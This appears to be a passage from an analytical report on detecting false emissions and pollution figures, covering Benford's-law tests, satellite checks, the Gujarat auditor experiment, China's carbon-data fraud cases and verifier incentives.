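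Liu and colleagues used carbon measurements from 4,243 mines and 602 coal samples, and found that a tonne of Chinese coal released less carbon than most inventories assumed. In the samples, carbon made up about 54% of the coal by weight, after weighting by production, and about 92% of that carbon burned. This gives 0.499 tonnes of carbon per tonne of coal, compared with 0.713 tonnes using the default from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body. Liu and colleagues call their factor 40% lower than the default, but the difference is 30% of the default and about 43% of their own figure.

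One correction raises the estimate and the other lowers it. The table shows emissions for 2012 in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming for simplicity that all the coal was burned for energy.

| Coal used in 2012 | Default factor | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3.53 billion tonnes (old figure) | 9.2 | 6.5 |
| 4.12 billion tonnes (revised figure) | 10.8 | 7.5 |

Correcting only the tonnage would have moved the estimate from 9.2 to 10.8, further from the 7.5 that both corrections give. Inventories that start from the energy in the coal, not its weight, needed a much smaller correction, because Chinese coal has a lot of ash and therefore less energy per tonne, but its carbon per unit of energy was close to the IPCC default. That may be partly why the new estimate of total emissions fell by much less than 30%. For 2013, it was 2.49 billion tonnes of carbon, against 2.84 billion in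 a widely used European database. When the paper came out, IIASA (2015), a research institute in Austria, said in a statement that the new Chinese energy data would probably push the estimate back up.

### What makes a second record independent

Comparing two records does not reveal an error they share, however large it is. Suppose one record equals T + b + e1 and the other equals T + b + e2, where T is the true figure, b is the shared error, and e1 and e2 are the separate errors. The gap between them is e1 − e2, which does not include b. Two records that agree may therefore both be wrong by the same amount.

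For about 60% of the plants that Ackerman and Sundquist matched, EPA's database had taken its fuel data from EIA. At the 898 of these plants that burned ordinary fuels and sold only electricity, the carbon dioxide figures from the two sources differed by 1.9% on average. Ackerman and Sundquist warned against treating this as agreement between independent measurements, because both figures started from the same fuel data and could differ only in how that fuel was converted to carbon dioxide.

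Comparing a chimney monitor with a coal scale helps catch honest errors. The two instruments have different weaknesses, so a broken flow meter will show up as a gap between reported emissions and coal use. But the same company runs both instruments. According to EPA's *CAMD's Power Sector Emissions Data User Guide* (2020), generating units measure their own emissions and send EPA the results, along with their quality-test data. A company could therefore understate both its coal use and its emissions, and the two reports would match.

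Evidence from another party with a different motive is much harder to fake. A coal supplier is paid by weight, so it has no reason to record less than it delivered, and the buyer has a reason to object if it records more. The company could still hide coal use by overstating how much is left in its yard, but this gets harder each year because the overstatement accumulates. If the invented plant hid 100,000 tonnes a year, it would have to overstate its pile by 500,000 tonnes after five years. That is as much as the yard can hold, and a surveyor would see that most of the reported pile was missing.

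Comparing records from two parties does not always reveal a false report. A power station may buy coal from a mine in the same group, so that one head office controls both sets of invoices. Coal that a small mine sells for cash may be missing from both the seller's and the buyer's records. The Chinese provinces and the central government had opposite motives, but many of the same firms supplied the data for both totals, so a firm's omission could affect both.

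### Measuring carbon dioxide from above

Like the methane field studies, measurements of carbon dioxide in the air need no data from the company. A satellite measures how much extra gas the air contains downwind of a chimney. Multiplying the extra gas per square metre by the width of the plume and the wind speed gives the rate of emission. If the plume is 2,000 metres wide, the air above each square metre holds 14 extra grams of carbon dioxide, and the wind blows at 5 metres a second, then 140 kilograms pass every second. Over a year that is about 4.4 million tonnes, the same as the invented power station emits.

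The air above a square metre of ground already holds about 6 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so the satellite has to detect an increase of roughly 0.2%. A wind estimate that is 20% too low makes the emissions estimate 20% too low. NASA's two carbon dioxide missions return to a site every 16 days, according to *Improving Power Plant CO2 Emission Estimation with Deep Learning and Satellite/Simulated Data* (2025). That is about 23 passes a year, and clouds spoil some of them. If ten passes were usable and each measured emissions to within 40%, their average would be accurate to within about 13%. That could expose a large plant that had never filed a report, but not one that left 5% of its emissions out of its report.

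Satellites have been more useful for checking trends across a country. Liu and colleagues estimated that China's energy use grew by 9.9% a year between 2000 and 2010, against 8.8% in the national statistics. The faster rate fits satellite measurements of nitrogen oxides, which also come from burning fuel. This doesn't prove the faster rate is right, because the amount of nitrogen oxides per tonne of fuel changes over time, for instance when power stations install filters.

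Climate TRACE, a group that tracks emissions worldwide, estimates some power stations' emissions from the visible clouds of water vapour above them. *Closing Gaps in Emissions Monitoring with Climate TRACE* (2025) describes the method. Software trained on reported electricity output from the US, Europe and Australia estimates a plant's generation from its vapour, then multiplies it by an emission factor, an assumed amount of emissions per unit of electricity. Owners outside those regions cannot easily alter the result, but it still depends on other companies' reports and on the assumed factors. The method works only at plants with certain cooling towers or smoke-cleaning equipment. These are 4% of plants but produce about 43% of the emissions from fossil-fuel power generation. For the rest, Climate TRACE multiplies each plant's capacity by an average rate of use for its country and fuel,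 so the estimate would be the same whether the plant ran all year or stood idle.

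## Statistical tests for false figures

Regulators can check some reports against fuel invoices or satellite images, but for many pollutants they have only the figures that companies submit. Statisticians can still search those figures for patterns that honest reporting rarely produces, such as first digits in unexpected proportions, readings clustered just below a legal limit, and figures that repeat or barely change over time.

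### How often each first digit should appear

In many large sets of figures, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. Benford's law gives the expected share for each first digit d:

P(d) = log10(1 + 1/d)

For d = 1 this is log10(2), or 30.1%. For d = 9 it is log10(10/9), or 4.6%.

Steady growth is one cause of the pattern. If a plant's emissions rise by 7% a year, they take about ten years to go from 1,000 to 2,000 tonnes but less than two years to go from 9,000 to 10,000. The yearly figure therefore begins with 1 for much longer than with 9. According to *Manipulation testing based on Benford's Law for discrete scores* (2026), the economist Varian first noticed in 1972 that the law could help expose fraud in figures that people submit to support planning decisions. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits fairly evenly, so too few of their figures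 begin with 1.

Suppose 200 factories report how many pounds of a chemical they released, and an analyst counts how often each first digit appears. For each digit, the chi-square test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides it by the expected count. It then adds up the results.

| First digit | Expected share | Expected count | Observed count | (Observed − expected)² / expected |
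|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.1% | 60.2 | 42 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 17.6% | 35.2 | 27 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25.0 | 24 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 19.4 | 20 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 7.9% | 15.8 | 28 | 9.3 |
| 6 | 6.7% | 13.4 | 17 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 5.8% | 11.6 | 16 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5.1% | 10.2 | 14 | 1.4 |
| 9 | 4.6% | 9.2 | 12 | 0.9 |
| Total | 100% | 200 | 200 | 21.7 |

If the true figures follow Benford's law, the total will exceed 15.5 only one time in 20 and 21.7 about one time in 200, so the sample fails the test.

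The sample could fail even if nobody lied. Suppose 12 of the 28 factories whose figures start with 5 had no measurements and wrote "500" as a rough guess. Without those 12, the total falls to 12.4 and the sample passes.

### When the digit test misleads

*Global variation in GHG emissions disclosure quality* (Myllymäki, Pham and Sihvonen, 2026) lists rules of thumb for data that should follow Benford's law. The numbers should measure the size of something, have no built-in minimum or maximum other than zero, and include more small values than large ones. Permit numbers and serial numbers don't qualify because somebody assigned them. Figures in a narrow range don't qualify either. If every plant in an industry emits between 40,000 and 90,000 tonnes, no accurate figure can begin with 1.

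A reporting threshold can make honest figures depart from Benford's law. Suppose sites that must report emit between 25,000 tonnes and 1 million tonnes, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Only about 19% of their figures will begin with 1, because the registry contains no site between 10,000 and 20,000 tonnes. An analyst who expected the 30% that the law predicts would wrongly suspect a thousand honest companies of false reporting. *Application of the Newcomb-Benford Law in biological exposure studies* warns that uninformed use of the law can also label honest data in that field as falsified.

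The chi-square total also depends on the size of the sample. The percentages in the table would give a total of 217 for 2,000 factories, and in a very large dataset even a trivial departure from the expected shares fails the test. Analysts therefore also use the mean absolute deviation, the average gap between the observed and expected shares, which is 3.0 percentage points in the invented sample.

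That measure has the opposite weakness: chance alone makes it large in small samples. Myllymäki and colleagues examined about 23,000 yearly emissions figures published by companies in 42 countries. To compare groups of countries, they drew random samples of 300 figures and found an average gap of 1.4 points, a violation by their benchmark. But samples of 300 from data that followed Benford's law perfectly would also show an average gap of about 1.4 points. In the full dataset the gap for direct emissions is only 0.2 points, so their digit results are weak evidence of misreporting.

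Passing the test is also weak evidence of honesty. If every company reported exactly half of its true emissions, figures that should begin with 2 or 3 would begin with 1. Under Benford's law, those figures make up 17.6% + 12.5% = 30.1% of all figures, which is the share that should begin with 1. The other digits would also keep their expected shares, and the same is true for any constant fraction, so the test would miss the under-reporting.

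Someone who knows Benford's law can also invent figures to fit it. Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues (2025), in *Robust inference under Benford's law*, developed tests for customs declarations by traders who do this. They claim only that the tests can point to cases that deserve closer checks, not that they detect fabrication with certainty.

### Testing the Toxics Release Inventory

Because factories choose how to estimate their releases, TRI figures show "a wide variation in accuracy", according to EPA's *Air Pollutant Report Help*. In one of its two tests of the figures, *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with the concentrations of the same chemicals at EPA's pollution monitors. The plants had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors did not always show similar drops in concentration.

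De Marchi and Hamilton also used the monitors as a control for the digit test. If the first digits of a chemical's monitor readings became steadily less common from 1 to 9, they expected the plants' reports for that chemical to follow Benford's law. The reports for lead and nitric acid did not, so they concluded that plants were probably not reporting accurate estimates for these two heavily regulated chemicals.

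The digit test cannot show which plants reported wrong figures, by how much, or whether anyone meant to deceive. The monitors cannot show this either, because they measure lead from every source nearby. If a plant accounts for 40% of the lead reaching a monitor and really does halve its emissions, the reading falls by only 20%.

Currie and Schmieder (2008), in *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health*, cite this work as evidence that plants under-reported lead and nitric acid, but a digit test cannot establish that. They also cite Koehler and Spengler (2007), who found systematic under-reporting in the aluminium industry. Plants that make the same product by similar processes should release similar amounts per tonne, so an analyst studying one industry can estimate how much is missing as well as identify odd figures.

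Other evidence is more favourable to the reports. Natan and Miller (1998) audited plants that had reported large changes in the programme's early years and found that changes in operations and production levels explained more than 90% of the reductions. Most of the decline is therefore unlikely to have been invented, though the audits do not show that the starting figures were right.

Zahran, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied Benford's law to lead reports from before and after EPA tightened its oversight in 2001. They found a significant improvement, which puzzled them because the chance of an audit and the expected penalty for misreporting had apparently both fallen. They suggest that the new requirements made firms invest in better record-keeping, and that the public had become more aware of the dangers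 of lead. The improvement could also reflect a change in which plants filed. According to Currie and Schmieder, EPA had lowered the reporting thresholds for persistent chemicals in 2000, and a new mix of large and small plants can change the distribution of digits even if no plant becomes more accurate.

*Validating self-reported Toxic Release Inventory data using Benford's Law* (2024) drew a more confident conclusion from data on 7,684 sites in areas that had suffered floods. The first digits fitted the law closely, with frequencies that differed from it by about a third of a percentage point on average. The paper says that this validates the dataset and indicates "a lack of widespread data errors or manipulation". The fit does not validate the dataset, because it would be just as good if every site had left out 30% of its releases.

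Monitors placed around a plant are better evidence than tests on the digits of its reported figures. EPA required 20 industrial plants to install them temporarily along their perimeters. Song (2025), reporting for the investigative newsroom ProPublica, compiled the results, which did not match the companies' own estimates. EPA's press office acknowledged a "discrepancy" but told ProPublica that the agency had not determined the cause. *Who's Counting*, a report by the campaign group Environmental Integrity Project, extrapolates nationwide from the Texas regulator's findings of under-reporting at petrochemical plants. Its national estimate is reliable only if plants elsewhere resemble those in Texas.

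### Readings just under the limit

A company can avoid a duty by staying below a reporting threshold, but an official who must report whether a limit was met can also change the reading. China's air quality figures provide the best-studied case. From 2000, major cities published a daily air pollution index, and a day that scored 100 or lower counted as a "blue-sky day". The share of such days, p, fed into a yearly assessment of each city. In 2006 to 2010, a city with automated monitors received

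score = 20 × (p − 30%) / 55%

up to a maximum of 20 points when 85% of days were blue. One extra day was worth about a tenth of a point, and officials' prospects of promotion depended partly on such results. An official gained nothing by shading a reading of 150 to 140, but a great deal more by shading 101 to 99.

For *Effortless Perfection* (2013), Ghanem and Zhang obtained confidential daily data for 113 cities from 2001 to 2010. They estimated how common each pollution level was on either side of the limit and tested for a sudden drop at the limit. If 20 days fall within two equally narrow bands on either side of the limit, chance would put at least 15 of them in the lower band about 2% of the time, so two or three of 113 honest cities would show such a split. Ghanem and Zhang found sharp drops for about half the cities in the data on PM10, the particles that most often kept a day from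 counting as blue. They found none for sulphur dioxide or nitrogen dioxide, which rarely determined whether a day counted. If instruments or rounding had caused the drops, the other two pollutants would probably have shown them too.

Some crowding below a limit reflects real cuts in pollution, because a city that is running short of blue-sky days can close factories or ban cars. Ghanem and Zhang argue that this would push many days just below the limit but would not create a sudden drop at it, because cities can't control the wind well enough to hit an exact concentration. They also tested the concentrations themselves, since the formula that converts them into the index can create jumps. The earlier *Gaming in Air Pollution Data?* used the published index for 37 large cities and found a jump at 100. The jump grew after 2003, when a city's blue-sky days began to count towards qualifying for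 a national award.

To find out when the false readings occurred, Ghanem and Zhang paired similar cities and compared their pollution readings on days with the same visibility and weather. The paired cities differed most on clear days with little wind, when the clear sky gives residents less reason to doubt a low reading. The comparison shows when manipulation was likely but not which city of a pair was responsible, and they describe their evidence as suggestive. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation* (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimates that between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year were manipulated, which would be 11 to 47 days in a year with 280 such days.

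Myllymäki and colleagues found that companies report direct emissions just below round numbers, such as 10,000 or 1,000,000 tonnes, more often than just above them, although these numbers are not legal limits. Falls in direct emissions of less than 2% from the year before made up 4.2% of reports from countries with strong institutions and high concern about the climate, but only about 2% where both were weak. Real small cuts would produce the same pattern, and 64% of companies in the first group of countries had emissions targets, against 36% in the second. Companies reported these figures to investors and the public, not to a legal registry, so neither result measures how often companies understate emissions that an authority will check.

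### Figures that repeat or barely change

Emissions rise and fall with production, weather and breakdowns. Suppose a plant releases about 5,000 pounds of a solvent a year, and the true amount typically varies by 10%. The chance that the amounts in two years match to the pound is about one in 1,800, which is why EPA looks for repeated entries. But if the plant honestly rounds to the nearest thousand pounds, the chance of a match is about one in two, so a repeated "5,000" is almost no evidence of a false figure.

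A regulator can also look for figures that vary too little. If emissions at similar plants typically change by 10% a year, and those at one plant change by only 2% a year over ten years, the odds of that happening by chance are about two in a million. The plant may simply run more steadily than the others, so the regulator should compare its emissions with its output. Flat emissions are suspicious if production swung by a third. If emissions follow output perfectly, the company has usually just multiplied its production by a fixed factor.

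Other tests compare figures that should rise and fall together. EPA's *TRI Data Quality* describes a search for sites that hold large quantities of volatile chemicals, which evaporate easily, but report small releases to air. Missing data can also form a pattern. EPA's inspector general reported in September 2025 that when air monitors that take daily readings went offline, soot levels rose by about 4%. The rise was 9% at monitors that sample every third day, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *EPA study* (2026). Plants might pollute more when nobody is measuring, but smoke or storms could also knock monitors offline.

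### Why a flag is not proof

Suppose companies file 10,000 reports and 2% of them are false. A screen catches 60% of the false reports and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Honest reports | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 610 | 9,390 | 10,000 |

Only 120 of the 610 flagged reports, or about 20%, are false. A regulator that fined every flagged company would punish about four honest companies for each dishonest one. The screen is still useful for choosing whom to inspect. Inspectors who pick reports at random will find a false one every 50 visits on average, while those who work through the flagged reports will find one about every five.

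The regulator could investigate only the reports that fail two screens. If both screens have the rates above and their errors are independent, 72 false reports and about 25 honest ones will fail both, so about three-quarters of the flagged reports will be false. But the regulator will now miss 128 of the 200 false reports. The errors are unlikely to be independent in practice, since an honest plant that rounds its estimates may fail both a digit test and a repetition test because of the rounding.

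Machine learning can combine dozens of such signals, but the same arithmetic applies to its flags. The software also needs examples of reports already shown to be false. Most will come from past enforcement cases, so it will learn to recognise companies like those inspectors have already caught. A digit test does not produce a list of suspects, because a first digit of 5 is not suspicious in any single report.

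An alarming figure can be an overestimate. Boeing's factory in Portland, Oregon, reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air in 2015, 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. ProPublica found that this surge had not happened. Boeing had begun to count all the chromium-containing material it bought, although most of it had ended up on aircraft or in pollution filters. EPA had questioned the data, but the company replied that they were accurate, and the agency apparently took it no further.

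ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 plants whose reported emissions seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that replied, 29% said they had made errors. Some had put a number in the wrong place, and others had confused what they bought with what they released. That rate doesn't apply to the whole registry, because ProPublica chose plants with unusually high figures, where over-reporting is most likely. A company that has reported too much also has more reason to admit it to a journalist than one that has reported too little.

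## Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they check

A statistical flag cannot settle whether a report is false, so someone has to inspect the plant. In many programmes, the plant chooses and pays a third-party verifier to do this. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists financial accounts, food safety and environmental standards among the fields that rely on such auditors. The UK has given a similar role to company agents, who verify identities for the clients that pay them.

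### Why bad news is expensive for an auditor

Suppose an auditor has ten clients, each worth 1,000 a year in profit, and finds that one of them is over its pollution limit. If the auditor reports this honestly, it will lose that client and the 1,000. If it files a false report, it keeps the client, but it loses its licence and all 10,000 if the regulator finds out. An auditor that cares only about money will lie if it thinks the chance of being caught is below 10%.

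Suppose that five of the ten clients are over the limit and would all leave if the auditor reported them. The auditor would lose 5,000 by being honest, so it makes more money by lying unless the chance of being caught is above 50%. Threatening auditors with the loss of their licence therefore works worst where most plants break the rules, which is where the regulator most needs honest reports.

Competition makes the problem worse, because plants can shop around and an auditor known to be lenient will win business. An auditor who has agreed the result in advance can also skip the sampling and charge less than an honest rival.

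### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to hire private environmental auditors, after farmers sued over industrial waste in an irrigation canal. An auditor visits each plant in three seasons a year, measures pollutants in its smoke and waste water, and reports to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

From the start, the scheme barred audit firms from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the Board could cancel a firm's certificate for inaccurate reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

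The researchers and the Board tested a different system on every plant required to use private auditors in two industrial regions. There were 473 of these plants, mostly textile factories. They randomly chose 233 to follow the new rules for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.

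The researchers also introduced back-checks, in which independent staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings to test their accuracy. They came without warning, typically about ten days after the audit. In the second year the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

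### False readings

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this could happen. The auditors had reported 7% of these plants over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% were over it in the back-checks. A regulator who relied on the audits would have learned of at most one violator in eight.

The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, much like the Chinese air quality figures. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

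| | Auditors' readings | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks did not also cluster just below the limit, as they would have if plants had cleaned up just enough to pass or if the state had set the limit at a level most plants could just meet.

The 7% and 59% come from about 74 plants, so the second figure could be off by about 11 percentage points by chance. The researchers also favoured plants whose auditors worked under both systems, so these are not a random sample of plants under the old system. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the 52-point gap.

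Across eight air and water pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant to be within its limit. The new system cut that by about 80%, to roughly 5%. In 2010, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were less likely to report a plant as compliant under the new one, so the improvement did not come from better auditors.

To see whether more honest reports led plants to pollute less, the researchers measured pollution at plants from both groups about six months after the last audits, including plants that had filed no audit. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants). Nearly all of the reduction was in waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*,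 a summary by the research network behind the study, gives the reduction as 28% for air and water pollutants, but the paper reports it only in standard deviations.

Several plants under the old system had extremely high readings, which accounted for part of the estimated reduction. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They believe the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations.

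The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an accurate report. The Board warned of closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was less than 50% over.

### Which part of the package did the work

The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks, because every plant in the new system got all three. The 473 plants were too few to test each change alone. The researchers also argue that some of the changes would do little on their own. A plant that chooses its auditor can still look for a lenient one even if the fee comes from a central fund, and an auditor who never faces a back-check can take a bribe on top of the higher fee.

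Weaker evidence suggests that the checking mattered. Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling through 2009, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. There was no such jump under the old system. But accuracy pay began for all the auditors in the new system at the same time, so anything else that changed for them that season could have caused the jump.

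The other piece of evidence comes from plants under the old system. Auditors who had recently been back-checked at one of these plants reported more accurately at the others, presumably because they realised they could be checked. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

Simple arithmetic also supports back-checks. If colleges repeat a random fifth of an auditor's readings, and the auditor falsifies one reading at each of five plants, there is a 67% chance that the colleges will repeat at least one of the false readings. With ten plants, the chance is 89%. Pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little, but that variation wouldn't explain why an auditor's readings are always lower than the back-checks.

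Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not hold for other sectors or countries. The Board punished serious violations, and about 10% of the plants had their utilities cut off at least once in the year before the study. Where a regulator does not act on the violations auditors report, honest audits would probably not make plants cleaner. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might collude with the auditors. In fields such as financial accounting, where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, reassigning auditors at random every year would be wasteful.

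About 30% of the plants in both groups submitted no audit in the first year. Some had closed or changed their products, and others disputed that they had to file. The new rules for auditors did not noticeably increase filing.

### What India adopted

The Board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the reforms needed the High Court's consent and did not start until 2015. According to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, auditors would have their work "double-checked for accuracy". Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee.

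The on-site checks had still not begun in 2019, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. Officials read the audit reports instead. 3ie suggests that a shortage of money or staff, or pressure from existing auditors, might explain the delay. Gujarat had adopted random assignment and fixed fees but not the on-site checks, the part with the most evidence of a separate effect. The 80% fall in false readings may therefore not apply to the scheme as it ran then.

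Other states studied the model but did not copy it. Andhra Pradesh and Odisha had no court order requiring private audits and no existing body of auditors, so firms there only had to certify their own compliance each year.

India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules in August 2025, which require random assignment of auditors to projects. Auditors cannot have a financial interest in a project or check their own earlier work, and the government can ban those who falsify data. But the rules leave fees and the method of payment to later guidelines. They also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which seems to allow a company to choose its auditor for some purposes. Policy Circle's commentary *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that the system still needs pooled fees, auditor rotation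 and repeat audits of riskier plants.

### Falsified coal data in China

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021. At first it covered only power companies, which had to hand over allowances for their 2019 and 2020 emissions. Also in July 2021, reports showed that a Beijing consultancy, Zhongtan Nengtou, had falsified data for its clients, according to Climate Cooperation China's *MEE publishes list of firms that supported data manipulation*. From October to December, the environment ministry sent 31 inspection teams around the country to test coal samples and check reports, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

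S&P Global (2022) describes four firms that the ministry named in March 2022. The ministry accused one of them, Zhongtan Nengtou, of forging coal tests and advising power companies to submit fake samples. The firm's contracts had promised to turn clients' losses on allowances into profits. A laboratory, Liaoning Dongmei, had put false dates on its test reports.

The other two firms were verifiers. At SinoCarbon, the people who signed the reports had not done the checking, and Qingdao Xinuo's staff "mainly walked around and took pictures" on site visits. Both had ignored obviously false test reports, according to the ministry. SinoCarbon replied that quarantine rules had disrupted its work and that companies had given it falsified documents. The other three firms did not respond to S&P Global. Reuters corrected its article *China slams firms for falsifying carbon data* to make clear that the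 ministry's accusations varied from firm to firm.

The verifiers' failure is hard to blame on the usual conflict of interest. Under China's trading rules, provincial environment departments organise the verification and can hire outside firms to do it, so the plant does not have to pay the verifier. Evidently, this does not guarantee careful work if nobody repeats the checks, because a verifier on a fixed fee can still save money by skipping them.

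The ministry's rules gave plants a reason to cheat. A plant that did not test its coal every month had to assume that the coal contained 0.03356 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule, a figure set deliberately high. According to S&P Global (2022), companies faked samples to avoid using it. Suppose a plant burns 20 million gigajoules of coal that actually contains 0.026 tonnes of carbon per gigajoule. If all the carbon burns, the plant emits 1.91 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, but the default gives 2.46 million. A plant that had thrown its samples away would have to overreport its emissions by about 550,000 tonnes or fake the samples.

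A fake sample can therefore bring a report closer to the truth. If this plant submitted invented samples showing 0.025, it would under-report by 4%, whereas using the lawful default would make it over-report by 29%. Counting falsified reports does not show how far the registry's total was wrong, or in which direction.

In June 2022 the ministry lowered the default to 0.03085. For the hypothetical plant, that cuts the penalty for missing samples from about 550,000 tonnes to 360,000. The smaller penalty weakens the motive for fraud without removing it, but also weakens the reason to test coal honestly.

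From April 2022, power plants also had to update their data quality control plans on a government platform, according to *《关于做好2022年企业温室气体排放报告管理相关重点工作的通知》解读*, the official guide to that year's rules from China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment. A national regulation in force since May 2024 bars a firm from both preparing and verifying emissions reports in the same province. This addresses the conflict of interest when a firm checks its own work, but it would not have stopped a verifier from taking photographs and leaving.

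### Accredited verifiers in the EU

Operators in the EU carbon market choose and pay their verifiers, but each verifier needs accreditation from a national body. That body examines the verifier's competence and impartiality, watches its staff at work, and can suspend it. Accreditation bodies from other countries review the national body through an association, European co-operation for Accreditation. A verifier may not check figures that it helped to prepare. The person who leads a client's verification must step aside after several years, but the verifier can keep the client.

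Verifiers test samples of the data and normally visit the site. They cannot approve a report if the remaining errors exceed 5% of emissions, or 2% at installations that emit over 500,000 tonnes a year. If a verifier refuses to approve a report, the authority estimates the emissions and must avoid underestimating them, so the operator has a strong interest in getting approval.

In *The integrity and implementation of the EU ETS*, the European Court of Auditors (2015) found weaknesses in how national authorities had applied the rules on monitoring, reporting and verification between 2008 and 2012. The report does not estimate how many tonnes of emissions were missing.

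Accreditation and peer review have the same limitation, because they mainly test whether a verifier is qualified and follows its procedures. Gujarat's auditors also had certificates, which the Board renewed every two years. EU verifiers probably make smaller errors, since they can check reports against fuel invoices, and an auditor measuring smoke has no similar record. But only independent checks of a random sample of verified reports could show how much smaller those errors are.

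### Forest offsets in California

An offset credit represents a tonne of carbon dioxide that a project claims to have kept out of the air or removed from it. Companies can use credits to offset some of their own emissions, so when a verifier approves too many, some of those emissions aren't really offset. Duflo and colleagues list offset verification among the audits with the same conflict of interest. The conflict may be worse than in a factory audit, because buyers can use a worthless credit as easily as a good one and so have less reason to object than a coal buyer who receives a short delivery.

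In California's carbon market, forest owners hire state-accredited verifiers. *Systematic over-crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (Badgley et al., 2022) compared project records with forest survey data. It estimated that the programme had over-issued credits by 30.0 million tonnes (uncertainty range 20.5 to 38.6 million), or 29.4% of the credits examined.

The main cause was the programme's rule, not the verifiers. The programme gives a forest credits at the start for holding more carbon than the regional average. If the average is 100 tonnes an acre and a forest holds 130, the owner can earn credits for the extra 30 even if they never planned to cut any trees. Owners of naturally dense forests therefore had the most to gain from joining. Even a fully independent verifier would have measured 130 tonnes and approved the credits, just as an inspector can confirm that a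 company correctly applied a bad emission factor.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Extra cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Small once the software exists | Worked in Gujarat alongside other changes; nobody tested it alone |
| Fixed fee from a central fund | 45,000 rupees an audit in Gujarat, against 24,000 before | Worked in Gujarat alongside other changes |
| Rotation | Each new auditor has to learn the plant | Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit and 29% false readings |
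| Loss of licence, or other liability | Small, apart from proving the case | Gujarat's old system had this too |
| Back-checks | About a fifth more measurement, at Gujarat's rate | Worked in Gujarat alongside other changes; tentative signs of a separate effect |
| Pay for accuracy | None on average, but it requires back-checks | Reported pollution jumped when it began; no random comparison |
| More government inspections | Double the visits, in the test described below | Randomised test found only a slight rise in compliance |

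Rotation does not remove the conflict of interest, because the plant still picks the next auditor and can pick a lenient one. Liability for auditors has also worked poorly in Gujarat, but that may be because the Board seldom had proof. In the example of the auditor with five dirty clients, lying becomes unprofitable once the chance of being caught passes 50%. Back-checks can raise the chance that far. With a heavier punishment, such as a fine on top of losing the licence, a lower chance would be enough.

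Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole Gujarat package cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and had benefits of $7,300. They counted only equipment in the clean-up costs. The fee of 21,000 rupees (about $420) per audit accounts for a good part of the extra spending, and it is hard to avoid because the old price did not cover the work.

A regulator could instead send its own inspectors. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate experiment in India in which the regulator doubled its inspections of some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The regulator normally focused on plants it suspected, visiting the dirtiest up to ten times a year and half of all plants less than once a year. According to a model based on the experiment, these targeted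 visits cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would.

Random back-checks are still needed, because measuring how often auditors lie requires a random sample of their work, just as measuring how often firms fail to file requires random visits. Targeted inspections and back-checks also support each other. The 2018 study found that the regulator had poor information about plants, and accurate audits would help inspectors decide where to go.

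A back-check is possible only if the checker can measure the same thing again. A college can sample a chimney ten days after the auditor did, but nobody can retest the coal that a power station burned last March unless someone kept a sample. Some of Zhongtan Nengtou's client plants had kept none. A regulator that wants to repeat tests therefore has to make companies store samples and records in advance.

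## The UK ownership register before and after identity checks

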